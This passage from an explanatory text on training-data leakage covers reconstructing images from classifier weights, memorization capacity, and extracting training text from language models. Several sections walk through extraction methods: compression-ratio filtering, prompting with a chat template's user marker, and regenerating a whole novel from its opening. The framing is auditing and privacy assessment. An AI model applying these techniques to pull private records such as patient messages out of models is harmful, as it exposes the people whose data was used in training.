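Recovery gets much harder as the training set grows. With ten training photographs, all ten could be recovered from a network with as few as 50 units in each hidden layer. With 500, at most 8 per cent could be recovered, even from networks with 1,000 units per layer. The largest training set had 5,000 photographs, and Buzaglo and colleagues recovered some of them, at lower quality, from a network with 10,000 units per layer and about 131 million weights, or roughly 26,000 per photograph.

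Ordinary classifiers have far fewer weights than their training images have pixel values. The widely used ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and developers often train it on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. At the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, those photographs contain about 193 billion values. If each weight gives one equation, there are more than 7,000 unknown values per equation. An auditor might still recover a few unusual images, but the equations can't determine the whole set.

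Wen and colleagues also tested Haim and colleagues' method on VGG16, a standard convolutional network, after training it on photographs of celebrities. The reconstructions they kept had an average similarity to the nearest real photograph of between 0.039 and 0.047. That is very low, although an average isn't directly comparable with Buzaglo and colleagues' threshold of 0.4 for single images. If the hospital trained a large mole classifier on tens of thousands of photographs, this method would probably recover little. A small classifier trained on 50 photographs of a rare cancer would be much more exposed.

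### Other datasets that satisfy the equation

The solution may not be unique even when there are more equations than unknowns. *No Prior, No Leakage* proves that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the same search objective if the auditor has no outside knowledge of the data.

The proof relies on ReLU, the function that each unit in these networks applies, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. As long as a change to an image doesn't switch any unit on or off, ∇Φ changes linearly with the image. An auditor can therefore replace one training example with two others on opposite sides of it without changing the weighted sum.

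In a small example, an "image" has two pixels, (2, 1), and a coefficient of 1. We replace it with two images, (2, 2) and (2, 0), each with the original's label and a coefficient of 0.5. The network has a single unit with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1. The gradient has three parts. The two pixel values belong to the incoming weights, and the unit's output belongs to the outgoing weight.

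| Example | Coefficient | Gradient | Coefficient × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | (2, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 1) |

The last two rows add up to (2, 1, 3), the same as the first, so the search objective gives both datasets the same score. The same is true for a larger network if all three examples activate the same units.

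Conversely, two real examples with the same label and the same active units can merge into one that lies between them. If the real photographs are (2, 2) and (2, 0), the search may return (2, 1), a blend of two patients' moles.

Checking whether examples lie on the margin could rule out some false ones, but not all. In the table, the outputs 4 and 2 differ from the original 3, so this check could catch them. Haim and colleagues leave it out because the auditor doesn't know how large the output at the margin should be. Even an auditor who knew this could not always detect false examples. Suppose every training image is black in the top-left corner. For a network with one hidden layer that has fully converged, an auditor can split each image into one with a brighter corner and one with a corner "darker than black", and the network gives both the same output as the original. The two corners'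 values can differ by any amount, so there is no limit to how far the false dataset can be from the real one.

If the images vary slightly in that corner, the amount of variation limits how far apart the two versions can be. *No Prior, No Leakage* also finds that this limit loosens as a network comes closer to satisfying the equation, and concludes that longer training can make reconstruction less reliable. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two findings are compatible because the proof shows how far away a false solution can be, while the experiments show which solutions the search tends to reach.

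### Why outside knowledge decides the result

An auditor who knows that brightness in a photograph cannot fall below zero can immediately reject the false dataset, because it has a corner darker than black. The equation doesn't include this limit, so the auditor has to supply it by penalizing impossible pixel values and by choosing the starting candidates.

Two experiments in *No Prior, No Leakage* gave the attacker less knowledge about the training data. The first used 500 artificial examples, each a list of 784 numbers, all at distance 1 from the origin. The researchers started the search with candidates at various distances. Every run reached almost the same score on the objective, between 330 and 332, but the best reconstructions were further from the real examples when the starting distance was further from the true one. A good score was therefore very weak evidence that the reconstructions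 were right.

In the second experiment, they shifted every pixel value in the CIFAR-10 photographs by a fixed amount unknown to the attacker. They did this by adjusting the network Haim and colleagues had trained, which is mathematically equivalent to training it on shifted photographs. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, reconstruction failed completely.

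A developer could use such a secret shift as a defence, although *No Prior, No Leakage* acknowledges that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model. Without a shift, an attacker already knows the range of the photographs' pixel values, so the hospital can't cite the proof as evidence that its patients' photographs are safe. The proof is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to use a reconstruction as evidence, because a dataset that satisfies the equation may still not be the training data.

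The equation does have a unique solution for some networks. Shen and colleagues replaced ReLU with powers. If each unit passes its value on unchanged, the equation determines only a weighted sum of the training images. One-pixel images with values 1 and 5 are then indistinguishable from images with values 2 and 4 when all the coefficients and labels are equal. Squaring each value is not enough either, but with cubes or higher powers, the equation can determine every example on the margin. For the split in the table, cubing would make the last part of the gradient 3³ = 27 for the original example but (4³ + 2³)/2 = 36 for its replacements, so the sums would no longer match.

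This result requires a very wide network. A cubic network would need at least 4.7 million hidden units for images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, according to Shen and colleagues' formula. The result also doesn't cover ReLU networks, which the reconstruction experiments used. Even when a unique solution exists, the search may fail to find it. Shen and colleagues improved the search by replacing a stuck candidate with two slightly different ones. Among 25 of the better CIFAR-10 reconstructions, 21 became more similar to the real photographs.

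*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that training data can be approximately recovered from another simplified network, in which training changes only the last layer. The auditor needs both the starting and final weights, and the network has to be wide enough. If the data vary along only a few independent directions, a narrower network will do. In the paper's experiments, the change in the first layer's weights revealed these directions, which made the search easier.

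Both proofs assume that all the training examples have the same length, meaning distance from the origin. This assumption is also outside knowledge, and it rules out the split described above. A point between two different points of equal length is always shorter than they are, so an example and its two replacements can't all have the same length. In the table, the lengths are about 2.24, 2.83 and 2. Real photographs differ in length unless the developer rescales them, and the auditor would need to know that the developer had done so.

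### Forged records

The fact that the false datasets above satisfy an equation does not by itself prove that training on them would have produced the same weights. Sometimes, however, different data do produce the same weights. In the one-weight model from the first section, an example pairing the input 2 with the output 6 moved the weight from 1 to 1.8, and an example pairing 1 with 9 would have done the same. A developer who used the first example could show the auditor a training record containing the second. The auditor could repeat the training step, get 1.8, and find nothing wrong.

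Researchers call this forging a training record. Forging one is much harder with a real network, because the substitute examples have to produce nearly the same change in millions of weights. But an auditor who repeats a long training run usually has to tolerate small differences, since different computers round numbers differently. If the hospital produced a training record without any messages from its HIV clinic, a close match with the released weights would support its account but might not prove it.

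### An attacker who knows all records but one

The weights are far more informative to someone who already has most of the training data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) studied an "informed adversary" who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct the missing one.

An attacker who knows all but one of a very simple model's training examples can work out the last one from its weights. Suppose the model's single weight is the average age of five patients, 41, and the attacker knows that four of them are 30, 35, 40 and 50. The five ages must add up to 5 × 41 = 205, and the known ones add up to 155, so the fifth patient is 50.

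The same advantage applies to the equation for the mole photographs. With 500 unknown photographs of CIFAR-10 size, the equation has about 1.5 million unknowns. An attacker who already has 499 of them needs to find only 3,572 unknowns, made up of the last photograph's 3,072 values and the 500 coefficients. False solutions are also harder to construct, because the attacker can reject any that alter a known photograph.

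Few outsiders have every training record but one, as this method requires, so Wen and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. They describe it as a way to check differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the model. The hospital has all the photographs, so it could run this test before releasing the classifier, treating each patient's photograph in turn as the missing one. If the method fails even with all the other photographs, a stranger who has only the weights should do no better with it.

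## How much training text can be drawn out of a language model?

Some of the text a language model outputs may be copied word for word from its training data, so the regulator could run the hospital's chatbot many times and look for patients' messages in what it writes. This is simpler than recovering a training photograph from an image classifier, which outputs only labels, so the photograph has to be calculated from the weights. The amount of text the chatbot's weights can store limits how much the regulator could find.

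### How much the weights can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information small language models can store by training them on random text. Random text has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. With ordinary text, a model that correctly completes a sentence may have memorized the sentence or may just know English.

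Each text in the experiment was a string of 64 tokens, and the researchers picked every token at random from 2,048 possibilities. It takes 11 bits (yes-or-no answers) to single out one of 2,048 possibilities, so a whole text contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives the text a probability p, someone who has the model needs only log₂(1/p) more bits to pin the text down. The model has memorized the rest:

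memorized bits = 704 − log₂(1/p)

For example, a model that gives a text a probability of 1 in 16 leaves 4 bits to specify, so it has memorized 700.

Morris and colleagues added up the memorized bits over all the texts and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. Models with 100,000 to 20 million weights memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

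Later measurements vary. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports 3.95 bits per weight for fine-tuning all the weights of a small model, and between 2.0 and 3.4 for training only a LoRA add-on. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for models that had to memorize random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for facts. The figure depends on what the model stores and how long it trains, and applying it to a model thousands of times larger is an extrapolation.

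With that caution, a model with 70 billion weights could store about

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits ≈ 32 GB

Developers now train models of this kind on around 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is 60 terabytes of plain text, about 1,900 times what the weights could hold. Morris and colleagues put the figure at 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, which fits compressed text better than plain text. Even on their figure, the model could store less than half a per cent of its pre-training data.

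Fine-tuning data can be small enough to fit even in a LoRA add-on. Tan and colleagues calculate that an add-on with 40 million weights, a plausible size for a model with 7 billion weights, could hold about 10 megabytes. That is enough for 20,000 uncompressed patient messages of 500 characters each.

### Why a model stores some texts whole

Models store their training text very unevenly. If a model spread those 252 billion bits (about 32 GB) evenly over 15 trillion tokens, it would store one bit for every 60 tokens, too little to recover any text. But a 100,000-word novel is only about 600 kilobytes, or one fifty-thousandth of 32 GB, so a model could store thousands of novels whole and still keep almost nothing specific about most web pages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost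 completely from open-weight models.

Repetition is a large part of the reason. Each time a text appears in training, the training process adjusts the weights to predict it better. Tan and colleagues showed this by planting invented eight-digit identification numbers as secrets in a fine-tuning dataset. They included each number between one and 16 times, then trained a LoRA add-on for a small Qwen model with three passes over the data. The last column below converts the average number of stored bits into rough odds of guessing a number correctly.

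| Times the number appeared in the data | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Odds of guessing it in one try |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| Once | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 times | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 times | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

A patient number would therefore be very hard to recover from a model like this if it appeared in a single message, but much easier if the patient put it at the end of every message in a long correspondence.

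Besides repetition, memorization also depends on how common a text is relative to the size of the dataset and on when it appears during training, according to evidence cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026). *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the amount of extractable text grows roughly with the logarithm of model size, of repetition and of prompt length. Each tenfold increase in one of these therefore adds about the same amount of extractable text.

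A model can also produce a training text that it never memorized. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed, then gave them the beginnings of texts to complete. When the dataset was large enough, the models correctly completed training texts no more often than similar texts outside the dataset, because the texts they completed were predictable.

### Sampling first and checking afterwards

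Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* how to find memorized text without knowing what to look for. They worked on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 GB of web text. Its average error was only about 10 per cent lower on the training text than on new text, and many researchers had taken this as a sign that it memorized very little.

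They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. For a third of them they gave the model no prompt at all, for another third they made its early word choices more random, and for the rest they started it off with a few words from the web. They then had to find the memorized passages among all the invented ones. An obvious sign of memorization is low perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text:

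perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. But models also give very low perplexity to text that repeats one phrase over and over. Of the 100 low-perplexity samples the researchers inspected from the unprompted set, only nine were memorized.

Comparing the model with an ordinary file-compression program worked much better. Repetitive text such as "I love you, I love you" compresses well and is also easy for GPT-2 to predict, whether or not it was memorized. A random string of letters and digits doesn't compress, so if GPT-2 predicts one confidently, the string was probably in its training data. Carlini and colleagues divided the logarithm of each sample's perplexity by its compressed size and examined the samples with unusually low scores. This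 raised the number of memorized samples to 59 in 100, and to 67 in 100 for samples that began with words from the web.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" inspected 1,800 samples across all its methods and confirmed 604 as training text. Most were material such as news, log files and licences, but 46 contained the names of private individuals and 32 contained contact details. One of the 604 was a random identifier that occurred in only one training document.

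The same experiments showed that repetition and model size affect how much training text a model reproduces. One training document listed web addresses, some of them many times. In 10,000 attempts, the full GPT-2 reproduced every tested address that appeared at least 33 times, a version with about a quarter of the weights reproduced around half of those, and the smallest version reproduced none.

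Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the checking. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and counted every passage of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data exactly. To choose that threshold, they compared the datasets with news articles written after the datasets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

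For models with secret training data, they checked the output against 9 terabytes of public web text instead. The version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion weights produced about 628,000 different matching passages, and the version with 65 billion produced 2.9 million. Two versions of OPT, an older Meta model that had trained for less time, produced about 39,000 and 109,000. GPT-2 produced about 166,000, compared with the 604 samples that Carlini and colleagues had confirmed largely by hand. The earlier study had therefore been limited by the work of checking text, not by how much could be extracted. These counts miss any extracted text that was in the secret data but not in the public corpus, so comparing model families is risky.

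*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) reported verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2 per cent from a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 without using its training data. Researchers have also extracted training text from deployed chatbots trained to behave as assistants.

Much of the extracted text is of little interest to a privacy regulator. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) categorized 100 long matches to training data that OLMo 3 produced without a prompt. Of these, 72 looked like code and 8 contained licence or copyright notices. With a minimal prompt, only 12 of 97 matches looked like code.

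### How much does free sampling miss?

The regulator may find nothing even if the chatbot has memorized a great deal. Nasr and colleagues compared free sampling with a stronger test, in which the researcher gives the model the true beginning of a training text and checks whether the model continues it correctly. For one model with 6 billion weights, several hundred billion tokens of free sampling produced only about 35 per cent of the passages the stronger test had found, along with some it had missed.

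A small change in a prompt's wording can determine whether a model reproduces memorized text. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", it continued with the first 25 digits of pi, but with "pi is 3.14159" it gave the first 799. Similarly, the chatbot might reproduce a patient's message only after the greeting that the patient always used.

The position of the known words also matters for models that write by filling in blanks. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models and found that supplying both ends of a text extracted up to three times as many exact copies as supplying the same number of words from the beginning. An auditor must already have part of the text to do this.

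There is a way to estimate how much remains to be found. If an auditor has collected N memorized passages and n₁ of them have turned up only once, the chance that the next memorized passage will be a new one is roughly

n₁ / N

If 700 of 1,000 finds appear only once, about 70 per cent of further finds will be new, and the auditor should keep sampling. Nasr and colleagues used a refined version of this method, called Good-Turing estimation, to predict the total number of extractable passages. With too few samples, the estimate was much too low. When they sampled 500 times more text from the 6-billion-weight model, they extracted over 30 million passages, nearly ten times the estimate.

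### Letting the chatbot write the patient's message

These studies mostly recovered pre-training data, while the regulator cares about the data the hospital added. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to steer a model towards the data from its later training.

Chatbots use a chat template, a fixed format with special markers that show where the user's message and the reply begin. Developers usually introduce these markers only after pre-training, so a model associates them with the later training data. Someone who has the weights controls the exact input and can enter just the marker that opens the user's message. The model then writes that message, and usually the reply as well. When a company offers its model only through a chat window, outsiders can't do this as easily because the company normally fills in the template.

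Barbero and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 2, whose developer publishes all the training data. They focused on supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example questions and answers. They sampled a million texts from the version with 13 billion weights and searched the 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each text.

Few texts matched word for word. One of them was a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example had the same question, the same correct answer and the same working, but different wrong options. A standard measure of textual similarity is

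1 − (number of single-character edits / length of the longer text)

This pair scored 0.70 on string matching, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared meanings, using a Google model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. On this measure the pair scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Counting every text that scored above 0.95 as memorized, they conservatively estimate that string matching missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

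The template helped. In a comparison of 1,000 samples each, the average best score was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with only the marker that starts a new text. The model reproduced some training examples, especially those with many near-duplicates or with similar texts in the earlier training data, much more closely than others.

A high score for similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of copying than a long exact match. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of questions contains many of the same type, and a model that has learned the type will write new questions that closely resemble some old one. Comparing the samples with similar questions that were left out of training would show how often this happens. The measure is well suited to judging whether the samples are useful for training a model, since two maths problems with different wrong options are equally useful for that.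 It is less suited to checking whether patient information has leaked, because two medical messages with different names and dates are about different patients.

### Training a new model on the extracted text

To test whether the extracted text was useful, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a smaller OLMo 2 base model with 7 billion weights. They trained one on the original fine-tuning data and the other on about 930,000 extracted samples that another AI model had filtered and tidied. The extracted samples were shorter and totaled 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original data.

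| Benchmark | What it tests | Original data (%) | Extracted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Hard reasoning puzzles | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA | Facts, including obscure ones | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 51.1 | 55.3 |
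| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP | Reading passages and calculating from them | 59.5 | 59.2 |

The copy trained on extracted text did about as well on most benchmarks and better on three. Its main weakness was following precise instructions, such as a required format or length, where it scored 16 points lower. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the sampling produced too few such examples. Fine-tuning may have contributed little to some of the other scores, because the base model already had much of the knowledge those benchmarks test.

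This result also matters for data-free distillation. Li and colleagues had the teacher models generate their own questions, some of which may have been close copies of the teachers' training data. Barbero and colleagues likewise point out that, in distillation generally, a student trained on a teacher's output may be learning indirectly from the teacher's original dataset.

Barbero and colleagues also found memorization after reinforcement learning, which is more surprising. In this training, the model receives a question, tries out answers, and gets a reward for correct ones. Nothing directly trains it to write the questions. Yet when they sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a Qwen model trained this way on public maths problems, the model reproduced some of the questions word for word, followed by its own reasoning and the correct answer. The questions had also become more probable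 during reinforcement learning, some rising from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Barbero and colleagues don't know why this happens.

They then repeated the retraining experiment. They trained a Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 real problems, sampled new problems from the trained model, and used 57,000 of these to train a fresh copy of the base model. The two models performed comparably on four mathematics benchmarks.

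Tan and colleagues got a different result for secrets that appeared only in the answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning stored none of the planted numbers, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning stored most of the information in them. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and these almost never contained a secret, so the model was almost never rewarded for one. On ordinary addition problems, which the model could already solve, reinforcement learning stored some details of the training examples, but only about a third as much as supervised fine-tuning. For the hospital, this suggests that a chatbot trained to imitate doctors' replies is more likely to reveal a private detail from those replies than one trained on rewards alone.

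### Recognising a real message without the dataset

Barbero and colleagues could identify the matches only because they could search the true dataset, which the regulator doesn't have. If the regulator opens the patient's turn a million times, the chatbot will produce a million plausible messages, and some may be real. A message about chest pain that mentions a daughter's wedding could come from an actual patient, or the chatbot could have invented it.

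The regulator could rank the messages with the compression test or compare the chatbot's probabilities with those of another model. Carlini and colleagues confirmed their results with a web search, but the regulator could not do this because the hospital's messages were never online.

Another approach is to look for text that a model generates repeatedly. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, tried this on Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. They gave it short sequences, generated up to 30 continuations of each, and looked for groups of nearly identical continuations. They selected 888 groups without consulting the training data, and 85 of them, just under 10 per cent, matched a long training sequence. This success rate is low, but they searched only part of the training data and may have missed other matches.

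Even some of those matches may not have been memorized. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so Evo 2 could have inferred a sequence from similar ones. Stricter filters left 22 matches. Mao and colleagues then excluded those with a close relative among the sequences their prompts came from, which left four. Similarly, if the chatbot writes the same request for a repeat prescription 20 times, it may have learned the wording from hundreds of patients' similar messages rather than memorized one.

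The surest check is to ask whoever holds the training data to search it. OpenAI searched GPT-2's training data for all 1,800 of Carlini and colleagues' samples. The hospital could likewise search its data for the regulator's most suspicious messages without handing over the rest, but the regulator would have to trust the hospital's answer.

### Clues in the vocabulary

An auditor can also learn something about the data without generating any text. Every language model comes with a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, developers commonly start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Tokens are numbered in the order they are merged, so more common strings get lower numbers.

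The numbering is therefore a rough record of what was common in the sample. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compared GPT-2's token numbers with each token's frequency in a public collection of 9 billion tokens of web text. The rank correlation was −0.725, where −1 would mean that a higher number always goes with a rarer token. OpenAI never disclosed the text it used to build GPT-2's vocabulary.

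If a tokenizer's vocabulary includes the full name of an HIV drug as a single token, the name was probably common in the text used to build that vocabulary. This doesn't help an auditor learn about the hospital's messages, because the hospital took its tokenizer from the base model. The vocabulary would reflect only text that the base model's developer chose.

A second clue is in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Training has little chance to improve the embedding of a token that rarely appears. Such tokens, called glitch tokens, can make a model produce nonsense. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that their embeddings are often unusually short, meaning close to zero. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found unusually long embeddings among GPT-2's rare tokens, so an auditor should look for outliers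 in both directions.

A glitch token can suggest that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different data. The string must have been common enough in the tokenizer's sample to be added to the vocabulary, but its poorly trained embedding suggests that it was rare in the model's training data. Perhaps the developer filtered out a website between the two steps. The token can't show which documents the developer removed, or why.

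## Can an auditor show that a particular document was in the training data?

If a patient gives the regulator the messages she sent to the hospital, the regulator can calculate how well the chatbot predicts them, instead of having to pick real messages out of a million generated ones. The hard part is deciding how good the prediction must be to show that the hospital trained the chatbot on her messages.

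### Giving the model the beginning of a text

In discoverable extraction, the auditor splits the candidate text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The model receives the prefix and continues it, taking the most probable token at every step. The test succeeds if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

The result is only a yes or a no, and one token can decide it. If the patient wrote "sore" where the model slightly prefers "painful", the test fails, even if the model would write her exact words in 40 per cent of random attempts. Probabilistic extraction therefore measures the probability of the whole suffix:

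P(suffix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i of the suffix, given the prefix and the earlier suffix tokens. An auditor with the weights can calculate all of these probabilities by running the text through the model once, without generating anything.

If a model gives each token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 90 per cent, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. Even this low threshold requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. Models rarely predict unfamiliar prose that well, because most sentences could continue in many ways.

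### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this test to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random. The rest included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and tested whether the model would produce the second half of the window (the suffix) when given the first half. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They made the windows overlap heavily because an outsider doesn't know where the developer cut the book into training sequences. They then calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix the model produced.

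Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, coverage was below 2 per cent for most books, but it was about 96.3 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. This would not show up in an average, since the model reproduced only about 0.6 per cent of passages taken at random from Books3.

The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

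| Model | *Harry Potter*, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

The researchers then tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave it only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time, using a search that follows several probable continuations at once and keeps the best. They fed each piece back in and dropped the oldest text, so the prompt soon consisted entirely of the model's own output. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

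A high probability doesn't always identify the source, however. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it still completed passages in four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from websites. Similarly, the chatbot might complete the patient's message only because she had copied a paragraph from a public leaflet.

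### Why a match needs a control

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, used a deliberately absurd test to show that a model's ability to reproduce a passage is, on its own, little evidence that the passage was in its training data. They put passages in the prompt and asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat them word for word. It succeeded with 70.1 per cent of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6 per cent of 3,000 passages from after its training, because it was copying the prompt.

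More serious tests can fail in the same way. One published method searches for a strange string of tokens that makes a model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter. With a slightly relaxed version, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues got Llama 2 to produce both a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

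They therefore score matched controls, which come from outside the training data, in exactly the same way as the candidate. The controls should share the candidate's source, format and length. With N controls, the auditor calculates a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the candidate was also absent from the training data and is otherwise like the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. An auditor who claims memorization only when p is at most 5 per cent therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent.

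Suppose the regulator finds 99 matched messages to use as controls for the patient's message. To pass at the 5 per cent level, her message must score higher than the fifth-highest control. At most four controls then score at least as high as hers, so p is at most (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. With fewer than 19 controls, no message could pass at this level, because even one that outscored every control would have a p-value above 0.05.

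The 5 per cent applies to each candidate separately. If the regulator tested 1,000 messages that the hospital had never used, it should expect up to about 50 false claims.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this approach to measure how misleading short matches can be. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 control passages from articles dated after that data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly.

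| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate set by the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |

For the short suffixes, the false-positive rate (1.84 per cent) is about 24 per cent of the apparent extraction rate (7.54 per cent). A researcher who tested only training passages would have attributed the full 7.54 per cent to memorization. With 50 tokens, the model completed only one control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

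An auditor who uses probabilities can also detect more memorization with longer suffixes. To keep false positives to about 0.1 per cent, the test had to require a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token suffix, but only above about 0.000009 for a 50-token suffix. After subtracting false positives, the test found memorization in 2.64 per cent of the training passages when it used long suffixes and in 1.06 per cent when it used short ones.

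To test for whole books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each book with a newer one by the same author. The control for *The Hunger Games* was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later book in the series that came out after Llama 3.1 was trained. The later book quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly trained on, so they removed such quotations. They then used the highest score among the remaining passages in each control book as the threshold for its partner.

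For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Even 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average probability of about 38 per cent per token across the 50 tokens. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, but practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*. The thresholds are only the highest scores in particular control books, so they don't establish a false-positive rate, and a different control book might contain a higher-scoring passage.

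Only an auditor who can calculate probabilities can find evidence this faint. Someone using a chat window would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The regulator might therefore find good evidence that the hospital used the patient's message and still conclude that a stranger is very unlikely to extract it by sampling.

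### Weaker traces of training

Even when a model can't reproduce a training text, it may predict that text slightly better than if it had never trained on it. Membership inference looks for these weaker traces. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differed between inputs it had trained on and new ones. They tested this on commercial services from Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets came from hospital discharge records.

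With a language model, the simplest score is its loss on the text, which is the logarithm of perplexity and is low when the model predicts the text well. Some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. To correct for this, researchers divide the loss by the text's compressed size, as Carlini and colleagues did, subtract another model's loss on the same text, or look only at the least probable tokens.

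Researchers usually report a test's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Early results looked impressive, with AUCs of 0.86 for OpenLLaMA and 0.88 for GPT-3.

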